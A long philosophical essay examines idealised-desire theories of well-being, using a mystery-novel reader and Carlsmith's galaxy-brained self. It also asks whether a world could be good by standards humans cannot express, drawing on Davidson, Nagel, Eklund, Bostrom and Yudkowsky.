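Sobel's reason for idealising doesn't require omniscience. He points out that Williams asked only that a person have no false beliefs relevant to her choice, and Lewis only that she be able to imagine her options accurately. These weaker requirements help the mystery reader, who can imagine being fooled without learning who did it. She wants to read the book without knowing the answer, so her ignorance is part of the option, and an idealised self who pictured the option accurately would include that ignorance.

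But that self would also need to know how the book feels to someone who doesn't know the ending. Sobel cites his earlier argument that nobody could know what all their possible first kisses would be like. He accepts that this justification weakens to the extent that an idealisation can't forecast accurately. His reply to Enoch therefore works best for things like pineapple, which taste much the same the second time, and worst for things a person can enjoy only the first time.

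### Counting what people actually want

Enoch's second step, that actual desires give the wrong answers, also has opponents. Murphy defended a simple theory on which people are better off when they get what they actually want. In "The Problem of Defective Desires" (2005), Chris Heathwood argued that such a theory can deal with uninformed wants by distinguishing what is good for someone in itself from what is good for her on balance. Suppose that the woman's desire to marry her sweetheart has a strength of 10, and that the marriage would frustrate other desires of hers with a total strength of 30. Getting her wish is worth 10 to her in itself, but the marriage as a whole is worth

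$$10 - 30 = -20$$

so it is bad for her. No one has to ask what she would want if she were better informed.

Others count only some of a person's actual desires. Sobel discusses Donald Hubin, who gives authority to actual intrinsic desires. Mr Thirsty has no intrinsic desire to drink from the glass, because he wants to drink from it only because he thinks it contains gin. If someone is disappointed on getting what she thought she wanted, Hubin takes this as a sign that she never wanted it intrinsically. Robert Noggle favours the desires that a person identifies with more strongly. Enoch objects that philosophers who take this approach also have to explain why some desires count and others don't.

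Enoch thinks subjectivists begin with a reason to count actual desires. Railton's theory, for example, starts from the thought that a person's good must suit or engage her, and Enoch takes this to mean the person as she is. Sobel replies that if every actual desire counts, so do those a person regards as alien, such as an addict's craving for a drug he wishes he didn't want. A theory that gave such desires authority would hardly connect people with their own good. Sobel adds that people seldom feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. Parents, for instance, tell children to try a new food because they might like it, and visitors ask local people which restaurants are good.

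This reply works for restaurants, but a visitor who asks for a recommendation expects to have much the same tastes after dinner. If someone tells the mystery reader that she would prefer number theory once nothing could surprise her, she has more reason to think that the preference belongs to someone else.

The pineapple case seems to count against theories of actual desire, because the man doesn't want any pineapple. Defenders of these theories can answer by comparing whole lives. If he tries pineapple, he will want more and get it, so the life in which he tries it contains more satisfied desires. Trying it can therefore be better for him even though he doesn't yet want to.

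On this theory, being fooled by a novel is good for the reader because she wants to be fooled, whatever an all-knowing mind would want. Surprise stays good for her as long as she wants it. But suppose a surgeon offers her unlimited memory, and the operation would make her lose interest in mysteries and happily do number theory all day. Her present wish to go on being surprised counts against the operation, but the new life might satisfy so many more desires that the theory ranks it higher. The theory can therefore favour changing what someone wants merely because the new desires are easier to satisfy. It also implies that a world of ideal agents who don't want suspense lacks nothing that would be good for them.

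### What idealisation is for

The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks critics and defenders of idealisation both overlook the very different roles it can play in a subjectivist theory. He argues that subjectivism does require idealised attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists think.

The role that idealisation plays might matter. Suppose a woman who loves mystery novels has just had bad news and wants nothing at all this evening. One could idealise her to find out what she cares about when she isn't upset, or what she would care about if she knew everything. Subjectivists have an obvious reason to do the first, because their theory is about her attitudes and they want to get those right. It would probably show that she still loves mysteries. Enoch's question of why subjectivists should idealise at all is harder to answer if the procedure gives her attitudes she has never had.

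Antti Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, argues that Sobel's reply at best justifies part of a theory about what is good for a person, and can't be extended to moral or aesthetic value. His own answer comes from David Hume and Adam Smith. People who act on their immediate reactions get into trouble by their own standards, and may end up with ill health, garish wallpaper, a broken marriage or neighbours who don't trust them. They therefore learn to discount some kinds of reaction and rely on others. They can regret a hasty choice of wallpaper without believing that there is an independent truth about which wallpaper is good.

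Kauppinen defines an ideal point of view as the one that most reliably avoids a certain kind of trouble, and there are several because people face several kinds. An informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator helps with conflicts between people. An experienced and unprejudiced critic helps with boredom and lack of inspiration. A well-informed advisor with coherent desires helps people avoid self-defeating plans. Kauppinen's example is Lady Giga, a popular entertainer who dresses with great originality and is mean to her assistants. The critic would endorse admiring her and the spectator would not, but they don't contradict each other, because she is aesthetically but not morally admirable.

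This view can accommodate values that depend on our limits. Kauppinen's critic has good judgement but an otherwise normal capacity for pleasure, and the purpose of aesthetic judgement is to give people as much pleasure of taste and imagination as possible. A critic who could never be surprised would presumably be worse at judging mysteries for this purpose, so there would be no reason to idealise him that far. Kauppinen also argues that we need correction because of the human condition, which includes imperfect foresight and self-control, so an agent without those limits might not need an advisor.

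However, what counts as trouble depends on what people already want to avoid. One reader regrets every evening spent on whodunits, while another regrets only the evenings when she guesses the culprit. Kauppinen's account can explain why each might want to correct her first reactions, but it can't show that the second reader should share the first one's regret.

A comparison with colour gives another answer to Enoch. Even if being red is a matter of looking red to people, we can say that a thing is red if it looks red to people with normal sight in good light. A tomato is then still red at dusk, and a white wall is still white when someone looks at it through pink glasses. In *Normative Reasons*, Marko Jurjako uses this comparison to argue that a theory can make reasons depend on people's responses and still count only responses made under certain conditions. He also questions Enoch's claim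 that we ordinarily assume reasons are independent of us. He thinks we assume only that we can be wrong about them, which a subjectivist can accept.

The comparison with colour supports a mild kind of idealisation. Bees can see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that look plain yellow to us, but this doesn't make them better judges of which flowers are yellow. Similarly, an all-knowing reader may be no better at judging which novels are suspenseful than an alert human who hasn't read them. But people agree fairly easily on what counts as good light, and less easily on the best conditions for deciding how to live. A monk might recommend a month of silence, for example, and a gambler might reject that advice.

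### Who chooses the procedure

Carlsmith argues that even someone with a good reason to idealise has no satisfactory way to decide how. The problem wouldn't arise for a machine whose programmers had written "make paperclips" in a particular place in its code. One could make the machine more intelligent and check that the instruction hadn't changed, or just read the instruction and skip the idealising. Humans don't seem to have a particular place where their values are written. Idealising subjectivists hope that the procedure will turn a person's jumble of desires, habits and intuitions into definite values, so they can't test the procedure by whether it preserves those values.

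One of his examples is an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn him into an egoist, as it does most of its readers. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. If he reads it, he will think that it opened his eyes, but for now he regards it as brainwashing. It is unclear whether his idealised self should read it. One possible test is to distrust any influence that would have worked whatever its message, such as an orator who can convince anyone of anything. This test would rule out people's attachment to the town they were born in, since they would have grown attached to another, yet few of them think they were brainwashed. It would also allow the novel, which works through its particular content.

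Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure. One is to justify it without referring to the person's attitudes. Full information is the most attractive candidate, since it leaves out no fact. It would correct the mistake of a man who wants his puppy to be happy when the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. But idealisation is also supposed to resolve conflicts between things a person wants for their own sake, and if Hume was right that facts alone can't tell us what to want, full information won't do that. The result may also depend on the order in which the person learns the facts, and a mind that held them all might be too strange to guide them. Other conditions could be added, such as empathy or a calm mood, but each favours some values over others. Carlsmith asks, for example, why what people want when they are calm should have more authority than what they want in the heat of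 the moment.

The procedure could instead be whichever one the person actually favours. Yudkowsky's proposal partly does this, because it relies on people's own ideals. But she may be as confused about how to reflect as she is about what to do. Telling her to settle this by reflecting in the best way is like telling a group that can't agree on a voting rule to choose one by voting under the best rule. The approach also needs to explain why her wishes about her desires have special authority. Suppose she wants a colleague to fail and wishes she didn't. Both are desires, and it isn't obvious why the wish should take priority. Finally, the approach implies that she can't choose the wrong procedure. Some people would choose to fix their beliefs early and never examine them again, and we would like to be able to say that they chose badly.

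The remaining option is to use the procedure she would choose if she were idealised, but then one has to say how to idealise her for that choice. One could avoid this circle by requiring only that the person who comes out of a procedure would choose it. Carlsmith objects that this test is too easy to pass. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips will be glad of the brainwashing, because it led to more paperclips. Similarly, one procedure might turn the mystery reader into a number theorist and another might leave her with her novels, and she could approve of whichever one she had gone through.

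Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. Ten copies of a person could think for a thousand years, and another ten could spend a thousand years on each step of the first group's reasoning before accepting it. But a hundred copies might catch a mistake that ten had missed. Carlsmith compares the exercise to a game in which players try to name the largest number.

### Choosing instead of discovering

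Different idealisation procedures might lead to the same values, or agree on enough to be useful. Carlsmith doubts, for example, that many of his idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible. He tolerates a good deal of vagueness about the rest. Thoma's argument about the tenant supports him, because even if a person ought to have settled values, it doesn't follow that one particular set is already hers.

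Carlsmith's deeper objection is that idealising subjectivism can make people too passive. Suppose a woman should do whatever she would do with full information, and she now has it. To find out what she should do, she asks what she would do. But she would try to do what she should, so she cannot answer either question until she simply decides. Carlsmith admits that a theory based on desires can avoid this loop, because desires can arise without a decision to have them. He still thinks a person must sometimes create her standards instead of looking for them. He takes the contrast between passive and active approaches from Chang, whose diner could take the active approach by committing to the sorbet.

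A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed by the thought that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith answers that the friend may reject that self, even if every procedure for idealising him leads to it. What he would become under certain conditions is only another fact about him, and he has to decide what to make of it.

The mystery reader can therefore treat the number theorist as one advisor among many. She can ask what it has noticed and then go back to her novel, and it can't overrule her. She can't overrule other readers either, so if one of them understands what she is giving up and chooses to become an agent that nothing can surprise, Carlsmith's view doesn't imply that the choice is a mistake.

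It is not clear how such choices differ from whims. Carlsmith thinks they are unlike choosing between two identical bales of hay, because people care about the result and worry that they may be making a terrible mistake. He calls these choices in a sense infallible, but admits that he has no complete account of them. One commenter replied that all choices start from arbitrary desires and instincts, and that calling a choice of values infallible is like calling someone's taste in food infallible. The comparison removes some of the mystery, but it doesn't explain the worry, since few people worry that their taste in food is mistaken.

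Another commenter examined an argument for deferring to idealised selves anyway. If reasonable procedures agree, a person who ignores them misses something, and if they disagree, she loses nothing by following one, because every outcome is equally good. The commenter objected that someone with firm convictions does have something to lose. Suppose the reader gives agreement a probability of 0.2 and thinks that following the procedure would then be worth 10 to her. If the procedures disagree, she would give up her love of mysteries for an arbitrary replacement, which she counts as a loss of 5. Deferring is worth

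$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 5 = -2$$

so she should keep her own values. For someone with no convictions to lose, the second term is zero and deferring is worth 2.

According to a further comment, idealised selves usually reflect while the world is paused. They have no poor people to help and no disasters to prevent, so they may never feel the desperation that leads some people to devote their lives to a cause. Moral reflection might seem to them more like writing a novel they had always meant to write. If so, some moral commitments may depend on having too little time, much as people can only discover what they don't already know.

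Someone else hoped that everyone's idealised attitudes would eventually agree, and compared this with how people came to agree on how to measure the time of day, though they must once have disagreed about how to judge it. But clocks help people agree partly because the time doesn't depend on clocks, which is Enoch's point about the watch.

One could also treat idealising subjectivism as a stopgap until people understand value better. Someone who doesn't know whether attitudes make things valuable still has to decide what to do. Asking what she would want if she knew more will often prevent factual mistakes, like those about petrol or pineapple, whichever theory is true. The idealised self's wants would then count as good advice, even if they don't make anything valuable.

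The idealised self's wants are less helpful as a second opinion if that self is indifferent to surprise. The indifference might be an insight or a side effect of knowing every ending, and the reader can't tell which without a better theory of value. Until she can, it would be rash to give up her capacity for surprise if she couldn't get it back.

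## Whether a world could be good by standards humans cannot express

The idealised self who prefers number theory to novels wants something the mystery reader could study. A more powerful idealised self might want something it could not explain to her. It might tell her that a world of agents like itself would be far better than ours, and that no human could understand why. She can reasonably ask whether this claim means anything and, if it does, whether such a world could matter to her.

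### What people might be unable to say

People who cannot express a standard may only lack a word for it. English has no word for the pleasure a reader takes in learning that she suspected the wrong character in a detective novel. But she can describe this pleasure in a sentence, and if she and her friends talked about it often enough, they would make up a word for it.

People may also lack concepts that they could acquire with improved minds. Imagine a piece of music that lasts a week and whose last bars answer a phrase from the first morning. A listener with an ordinary memory would hear only some pleasant bars. With a much better memory, she would recognize the answer and could judge whether it came at the right moment. She would have trouble telling friends with ordinary memories what was good about it, though she could say it was a little like a rhyme.

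Strictly speaking, a standard of value is inexpressible if nobody can state it in concepts humans have or could acquire. It may depend on a concept that no human mind could hold, because any mind capable of holding it would have changed too much to be human. Where this limit lies is unclear, since we don't know how far a person can change and still be human.

A standard may also be too long to state, even if it is made of familiar parts. Suppose there are 1,000 possible worlds and a standard does nothing but sort them into good and bad. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to do this. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 characters, so the share of the sortings that strings of this length could single out is at most

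$$\frac{27^{100}}{2^{1000}} \approx \frac{10^{143}}{10^{301}} = 10^{-158}$$

Nearly every possible standard is therefore impossible for a person to state in a short sentence. But nearly all of them also look random. A standard under which worlds 3, 17 and 902 are good for no reason is hard to express, and nobody would take it for a deeper kind of goodness. So a standard's being hard to express is no evidence that it is worth meeting.

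### Valuing what one cannot represent

One argument says that a person can't value a world for meeting an inexpressible standard:

1. Nobody can state in human concepts the standards by which this world is good.
2. A person can value only what she can represent in her own concepts.
3. So she cannot value the world for meeting those standards.

The conclusion still allows that the world is good, and that she could value it for some other reason, such as its beauty.

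The second premise is doubtful because people can represent things indirectly. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that another planet must be disturbing it. He could think about Neptune, and want somebody to find it, though he knew only its effects. People can also value things they represent indirectly. A mother who doesn't understand her daughter's research in topology can still hope that it succeeds. The mystery reader can likewise want "whatever I would prize if I understood it". If that phrase picks out an inexpressible standard, she has represented the standard in her own concepts, although she can't say what it is.

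"Represent" therefore seems to have two meanings in the argument. If representing a thing means grasping what it is like, the second premise is false, as the mother's case shows. If an indirect description is enough, the second premise may be true, but the conclusion no longer follows from the first, because someone may be able to describe a standard that nobody can state.

Indirect descriptions can fail, however. Le Verrier later attributed an oddity in Mercury's orbit to another planet, Vulcan, which turned out not to exist. "Whatever I would prize if I understood it" may also fail to refer to anything definite, if what the reader would prize depends on the order in which she learned things. The phrase is safest for concepts she could acquire with some help, like the rhyme in the week-long music. If no human could hold the concept, "if I understood it" describes a situation in which she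 is no longer human, and there may be no fact about what she would prize then.

Even a successful description conveys at best the standard's authority, without its content or reasons. The mother can't see any elegance in her daughter's theorem, so she doesn't admire it for that. Likewise, the reader would value the strange world as something she would prize, not for whatever makes it worth prizing.

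### The galaxy and the puppies

To show what trusting such a description might involve, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It shows him its ideal world, in which complex patterns of light bounce between tiny machines that resemble mirrors and seem somehow to flow. The machines are computing something that the galaxy-sized self has a concept for and Carlsmith doesn't. It warily tells him that the thing is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When he asks whether the thing is conscious, the closest short answer is no.

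Carlsmith imagines that he can create either this world or one where happy puppies play in the grass. He can see what is good about the puppies. The galaxy-sized self warns him that choosing them would be an absurdly serious mistake. By hypothesis, he would agree if he went through the procedure that created that self. But he can't tell whether the procedure would show him something precious or turn him into an alien that strangely likes mirrors, and he isn't sure that this question has an answer.

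One might try to settle the matter by calculating expected value. Suppose the puppies are worth 1, and the galaxy-sized self claims that its world is worth a million. If Carlsmith gives the claim one chance in 100,000 of being true, the mirrors are worth

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 10$$

and he should choose them. But the galaxy-sized self could just as easily have claimed a billion. The calculation also assumes a common scale for mirrors and puppies. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, that scale comes from the gambles a person would accept, and Carlsmith can't say how much risk to the puppies he would accept for the mirrors unless he has already decided how far to trust his advisor.

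The advisor could try to earn his trust by correctly predicting that he would love pineapple, or by recommending ten novels that he enjoys. This would be good evidence that it knows his tastes, but weaker evidence about the mirrors, which don't appeal to any taste he has.

Carlsmith also worries that the exercise proves too much, since one could apply it to an ant or even a rock. An ant whose mind was enlarged until it had full information would presumably value something, but it is strange to suppose that the ant really values that now. A woman deciding whether to put down her old dog will want to know if he is in pain, not what he would say if he had a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith asks what makes humans different.

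A possible answer is that humans, unlike ants, want to be corrected. The reader would like to know if she has misjudged a novel, and she may hope to become wiser. This gives her some reason to listen to a self that has changed in the ways she hopes to. But it gives her little reason to defer to a self that has changed in ways she can't conceive of, since she has never hoped for those changes.

### Values we may already have

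The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more optimistic. In "Transhumanist Values" (2005), he defends using technology to extend human capacities, partly because the lives open to humans may be a tiny fraction of those possible. Chimpanzees can't understand human ambitions, philosophy or friendships, and he thinks we may be equally unable to imagine the lives of "posthumans", beings whose capacities greatly exceed ours. In "Letter from Utopia", a posthuman tells present-day humans that words like "happy" were invented for human experience and don't describe its own.

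Bostrom argues that some posthuman goods could already be values for us because of the dispositions we have now, even though we can't yet appreciate those goods. He relies on Lewis's theory, in which values are what people would be disposed to value if they could fully imagine it. People may have dispositions they have never had a chance to exercise, just as someone who has never tasted pineapple may be disposed to like it. Bostrom is therefore not asking people to give up their values for those of posthumans.

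This is a clear way for a standard to be both ours and beyond our grasp. But it works only if becoming able to imagine the posthuman life wouldn't change the relevant dispositions, because Lewis's theory covers only people whose dispositions are like the speaker's. The woman with the improved memory probably still qualifies, because she loved music before and now hears more of it. If someone has to rebuild her taste as well as her memory before she can enjoy the mirrors, her enjoyment may show only what the rebuilt woman is disposed to value. Bostrom's argument shows that posthuman goods might be ours, but each one would need a separate argument.

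Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, rejects the claim that posthuman life would be better, which he regards as central to the case for transhumanism. One difficulty for any such claim is that enhancement can change the standards by which people later judge it. A posthuman may be glad to have changed, but that wouldn't show that the change was good, because the person in Carlsmith's example who is brainwashed into loving paperclips would be glad too. The comparison with chimpanzees doesn't help much, because everyone who judges human life to be better than a chimpanzee's is human and may be relying on human standards.

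### Whether an untranslatable standard is a standard

Carlsmith assumes that the galaxy-sized self values the mirrors and has concepts he lacks. But if nobody can translate what it says about the mirrors, one may wonder what makes its words a judgement of value and not just a noise that accompanies the building of mirrors.

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate an entirely unknown language. The linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word may mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit", or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing won't settle which, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and at one of its stages. Quine argued that a linguist could write several translation manuals that disagree with one another and still fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that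 there is no further fact about which is correct.

Suppose the agents in the mirror world flash a signal whenever the light flows in a certain way. A linguist might translate it as "good", "finished" or "in tune". On Quine's view, there may be no fact about which they mean, much as Armstrong and Mindermann found that a person's behaviour fits several accounts of what she wants. But Quine's signal has too many translations, whereas an inexpressible standard would have none. His argument therefore gives us a reason to doubt any confident report of what the agents value, but it doesn't show that their values lie beyond human concepts.

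Donald Davidson argued that nothing could show this. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he attacked the idea that other minds might organise the world in ways we could never translate. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a group of speakers had concepts wholly different from ours, we could translate none of their language.
2. To count what they do as speaking a language, we must suppose that many of their sentences are true.
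3. We understand what it is for a sentence of another language to be true only by way of translation.
4. So we could never have good reason to think that they speak a language and that we can translate none of it.

The third step relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's work on truth. An adequate theory of truth for French has to imply, for instance, that "La neige est blanche" is true if and only if snow is white. Here "snow is white" translates the French sentence. Davidson thought that we cannot make sense of truth in a foreign language without such translations.

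He made a related argument about partial failures, that disagreement always needs a background of agreement. If a friend points at a ketch and calls it a yawl, we can conclude that he uses the word differently or has misjudged the position of a mast, but only because we agree with him about so much else, including that there is a boat. The same may hold for values. We can begin to understand the builders of the mirrors as wanting something if they avoid damage, help one another and repair what they have built. If nothing they do makes sense as an attempt to get or protect anything, it is hard to see why we should say that they value the light.

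This argument is a problem for anyone who says that a world might be good by standards with no connection to ours. It is less of a problem for the galaxy-sized self, which speaks English, understands puppies and compares its project with jazz. We could translate everything it thinks except its highest aims.

Davidson considered a case like this, in which we can translate Saturnian and a Saturnian can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. He asked how we would know that the Saturnian was translating. If the Saturnian told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood him correctly. One can imagine a similar chain of selves between the reader and a mind the size of a galaxy, each slightly cleverer than the last and able to explain its values to its neighbours. Davidson's doubt seems too strong here, since a schoolgirl can have good reason to believe that her teacher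 understands a professor whom she can't follow. But the chain guarantees only that neighbours understand each other, and a person can also arrive at terrible values by small steps that each made sense to her at the time.

### The nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel answered Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Some people never develop beyond the mental age of nine, and they can't understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. Nagel asks us to imagine a whole species like this. If we lived alongside them, we could truly say that there are facts they could never conceive of, and those facts would remain if we vanished. One of them might then wonder whether the world contained things that none of them could ever understand. Nagel thinks the question would be meaningful and the answer would be yes, even though nobody was left who could give an example.

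We may be in the same position relative to minds greater than ours, whether or not any exist. Nagel's nine-year-old can wonder about Maxwell's equations without translating them. He needs only the general idea of a truth he can't understand, which is another indirect description. It seems dogmatic to tell him that he is talking nonsense, and just as dogmatic to tell a human who wonders about inexpressible facts the same thing.

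The example is harder to apply to value. Maxwell's equations describe something that moves the nine-year-olds' compass needles, whether they understand it or not. Suppose adult friendship is good in ways they can't conceive of, and the adults have vanished. A realist can say that such friendship would still be good if it existed, just as the equations are still true. A subjectivist needs somebody whose attitudes make it good, and the nine-year-olds' own attitudes may not extend to goods they can't conceive of. Nagel therefore gives the realist a good reply to Davidson, but someone who doubts that value is independent of valuers can still deny that there are inexpressible facts about value.

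The nine-year-olds do have the word "good", and it might apply to adult friendship without their knowing it. In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund raises a difficulty for this idea by considering a community whose words for "good" and "ought" guide its members' decisions just as ours guide us, but apply to different things. Call their concept good\*, and suppose that a world of flowing light is good\* but not good. Its builders pursue what is good\* while we pursue what is good, and neither group need be wrong about any fact.

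If we ask which concept people ought to use, each community can answer in its own favour, because we use "ought" and they use "ought\*". Eklund discusses whether there is a further question that neither vocabulary can state. He argues that realists who think reality itself favours one way of living have to rule out such rival concepts. They might show that any word that guides action as "good" does must refer to the same property. The builders of the mirrors would then disagree with us about what is good, and at most one side would be right.

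If Eklund's rival concepts are possible, a world can easily be good by standards humans can't express, but only in the sense of being good\*. The builders could make the same kind of claim about their mirrors, and so could a mind that loved worlds 3, 17 and 902 about those worlds. If rival concepts are impossible, the claim that the mirror world is good is about goodness itself, and humans can understand and doubt it even though they can't understand the reasons for it.

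### Good, and good for someone

A realist about value holds that goodness doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and so can accept that a world is good for reasons no human could grasp. The realist can even allow that a world without consciousness is good. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore asked his readers to compare a world of great beauty with a heap of filth, assuming that nobody would ever see either, and he thought it better that the beautiful world should exist. The mirror world might be good in the same way, but Moore could say what was good about his example. A realist who has no idea what is good about the mirrors has little reason beyond the galaxy-sized self's testimony to believe that they are good.

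An idealising subjectivist can also call such a world good, but only relative to people whose idealised selves would value it. If the reader's idealised self would love the mirrors and her neighbour's would love puppies, then on this view neither world is better in an absolute sense.

Whether the world could be good for the reader herself is a separate question. Railton held that what is good for a person must be something she would find attractive to some degree, at least if she were rational and aware, and that any other view of her good would be "intolerably alienated". Philosophers call this kind of view internalism about a person's good. *Internalism and Prudential Value* (Hawkins 2019) describes Rosati's two-tier version. On this version, something is good for a person only if she would want it for her actual self under ideal conditions for judging, and only if she cares, under ordinary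 good conditions, about what she would want under the ideal ones. Ordinary good conditions exclude being drunk, delusional or overcome by a strong emotion, but they don't require special knowledge.

Rosati's version doesn't require the reader to understand the mirrors. If her idealised self wants them for her, and she cares about what that self wants, they pass both tests. But if, when sober and calm, she doesn't care what a mind the size of a galaxy would want for her, the mirrors are not good for her, however strongly that mind recommends them.

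Hawkins thinks internalists should distinguish goods that a person already has from goods she could come to have. If she has something and is aware of it, it is good for her only if she responds to it positively. If she has it but is unaware of it, it is good for her only if she would have responded positively had she known. Hawkins's example is Samia, a newspaper writer who takes no pleasure in writing, is not happy doing it and sees no value in it. It is very hard to believe that writing is good in itself for Samia.

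But Hawkins argues that a future good need not attract a person now. Martha is an artist who suffers from recurring depressions and suspects, correctly, that they improve her work. Medication would give her healthy relationships and success in other pursuits, but make her less creative. Even if that life would be better for her, an accurate description of it may not appeal to her. On Hawkins's view, the reader might also have a future that is good for her but that no description could make her want. She would have to be able to respond to it once she got there, so moving her into the mirror world as she is would not benefit her.

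Sarch, who rejects internalism, also argues that no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with Rosati's two tiers. If he is right, internalism can't rule out an inexpressible good for the reader. But a defender of such a good must still explain how the reader benefits from something that could never please, interest or matter to her, and Samia's case suggests this is difficult.

Internalism allows the mirror world to be good for its own inhabitants, who may care about it a great deal. But this requires that it have inhabitants capable of caring. If the mirrors and everyone who tends them are unconscious, the world may not be good for anyone, and it could be good only on a view like Moore's.

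### A future without human values

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape it. He imagined that if things go right, the future will contain strange beings who trade unimaginable things and live lives he could never understand. If the inheritance broke, he expected the future to be dull instead, like a universe full of paperclips. This expectation gets some support from the number of ways to sort a thousand worlds, which is so large that a standard picked at random, without anyone selecting for value, will almost certainly be pointless.

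Yudkowsky thought losing some values besides boredom would also be ruinous. He mentioned a mind that enjoys the feeling of discovery without discovering anything, and one that makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them.

How much such a loss matters depends on how values combine. Suppose that a civilisation divides ten units of effort between enjoyment e and real discovery d. If its worth is the product e × d, the best division is 5 and 5, which gives 25. An agent that cares only about enjoyment will choose 10 and 0, which gives nothing. If its worth is instead

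$$\sqrt{e} + \sqrt{d}$$

the best division gives about 4.5 and the one-sided division about 3.2, so the loss is less than a third. Yudkowsky's examples are convincing to people who feel that enjoyment without discovery is worth nothing, but not everyone feels this.

Carlsmith points out that some of his friends endorse the values that are supposed to ruin the future. They would be content with a universe that repeated the best experience forever, or with people living in machines that gave them ideal experiences. If Yudkowsky is right, these friends are no better than paperclip makers by his standards. One could reply that humans would agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended.

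He also cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who observed that moral systems agree about ordinary cases and diverge in extreme ones. Utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity. Taken to extremes, utilitarianism might lead to a universe filled with rats on heroin, and a religious morality might lead to everyone singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. If so, there may be no single human standard for judging a world as remote as that of the mirrors.

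Critics call Yudkowsky's view parochial. In his essay, he imagines someone who says that a galaxy of agents unlike us could find great value in their own goals, and that only a bigot would mind. He answers that this tolerance is also a human value. A paperclip maker has no wish for variety or progress, so anyone who wants the universe to be wonderful and strange has to work for it. He adds that any criterion for improving on human morality would physically exist only in human brains.

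This is a good reply to someone who expects tolerance to appear by itself. It is less effective against a realist, because our knowledge of prime numbers is also physically present in our brains, yet other minds could discover the same primes. Yudkowsky thinks values are different because reality corrects an agent's false predictions but not its goals. That may be true, but the realist disputes it, so the criterion's location in our brains doesn't settle the matter.

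*It's OK to be biased towards humans*, an online essay, defends this bias. It argues that a book of the most wonderful theorems would be worthless in an empty universe, because no one would be there to read it. Yet its author would also welcome peaceful, artful and friendly aliens. The essay favours certain qualities that humans have and other beings might share. In the discussion that follows the essay, the author admits to being unable to define these qualities but expects to recognise them on sight. People may therefore be unable to state even the standards they already use. Unlike in the case of the mirrors, though, a person can apply the standard without stating it, by looking at particular aliens and finding that she likes them.

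Someone who can't see any good in a world may still have reason to leave it alone. Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who are odd only in spending their money on paperclips. Most liberals would regard the boxes of paperclips in their backyards as their own business. If a man woke up in a peaceful civilisation that devoted everything to paperclips and contained no suffering, Carlsmith thinks he should mostly leave its citizens alone, even though he would much prefer a world with more fun in it. He could likewise respect the builders of the mirrors because they care about their work, without sharing or understanding their standard. But he would have no reason to create such builders if they didn't exist.

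### If there are absolute values

The sceptic of the forum debates, who denied that anyone can separate a person's values from her ways of reasoning, thought there was no point in trying to give human values to a different kind of mind. He presented a dilemma:

1. Either there are absolute values or there aren't.
2. If there are, we should follow them instead of human values wherever we can discern them.
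3. If there aren't, we have only human values, which have no clear meaning outside human life.
4. So in neither case should we try to carry human values over to a mind unlike ours.

He compared the question with the history of geometry. People thought Euclid's geometry was the only one until the nineteenth century, when mathematicians found consistent alternatives. We can measure which geometry fits physical space, but in pure mathematics none of them is the true one. Similarly, we can test values against something outside us if they are like physical geometry, but we can only check whether they are consistent if they are like pure mathematics.

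The second premise threatens human values less than it seems to. Absolute values might include many human ones. A realist could hold, for example, that surprise is good for any being able to enjoy it. An agent that follows absolute values would then want the mystery reader to have her novels. The premise also applies only where we can discern the absolute values. If they are inexpressible, we can't discern them except perhaps through an advisor, and as we have seen, it would be hard to know when to trust one. People who believe in absolute values may then have no better guide to them than the things humans find good.

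The third premise treats a gradual loss of clarity as a sudden one. The reader's love of surprise is easy to apply to a child and fairly easy to apply to a dog that finds a hidden biscuit. It is harder to apply to someone who can remember a week of music note by note, and it may not apply to the mirrors at all. Human values can guide us in judging lives somewhat unlike human ones, even if they no longer can once the differences are large enough. In those cases, people may have to decide how to extend their values, as Carlsmith thinks they must sometimes do anyway.

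The sceptic also complained that an AI devoted to human values would turn the universe into a rest home for humans and leave no room for anything else to develop in interesting ways. One participant asked why, if he wanted an interesting universe, he didn't aim for one explicitly. Another asked why an AI that served human wishes would build a universe that humans found disappointing. Both participants treated his wish for an interesting universe as one more human value. He might answer that he wants the universe to be interesting by standards other than his own, but this is again an indirect description, and a universe that fascinated only paperclip collectors would satisfy it.

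Hanson thought the hard problem was deciding which features of ourselves should endure. Some seem hopelessly provincial and others more universally good, and he asked how anyone could judge this systematically. A reader would readily agree that a good world need not contain vicars, but would find it harder to accept that it need not contain surprises. This may be because surprise matters more than vicars, or only because the reader has never met anyone who could live well without surprise.
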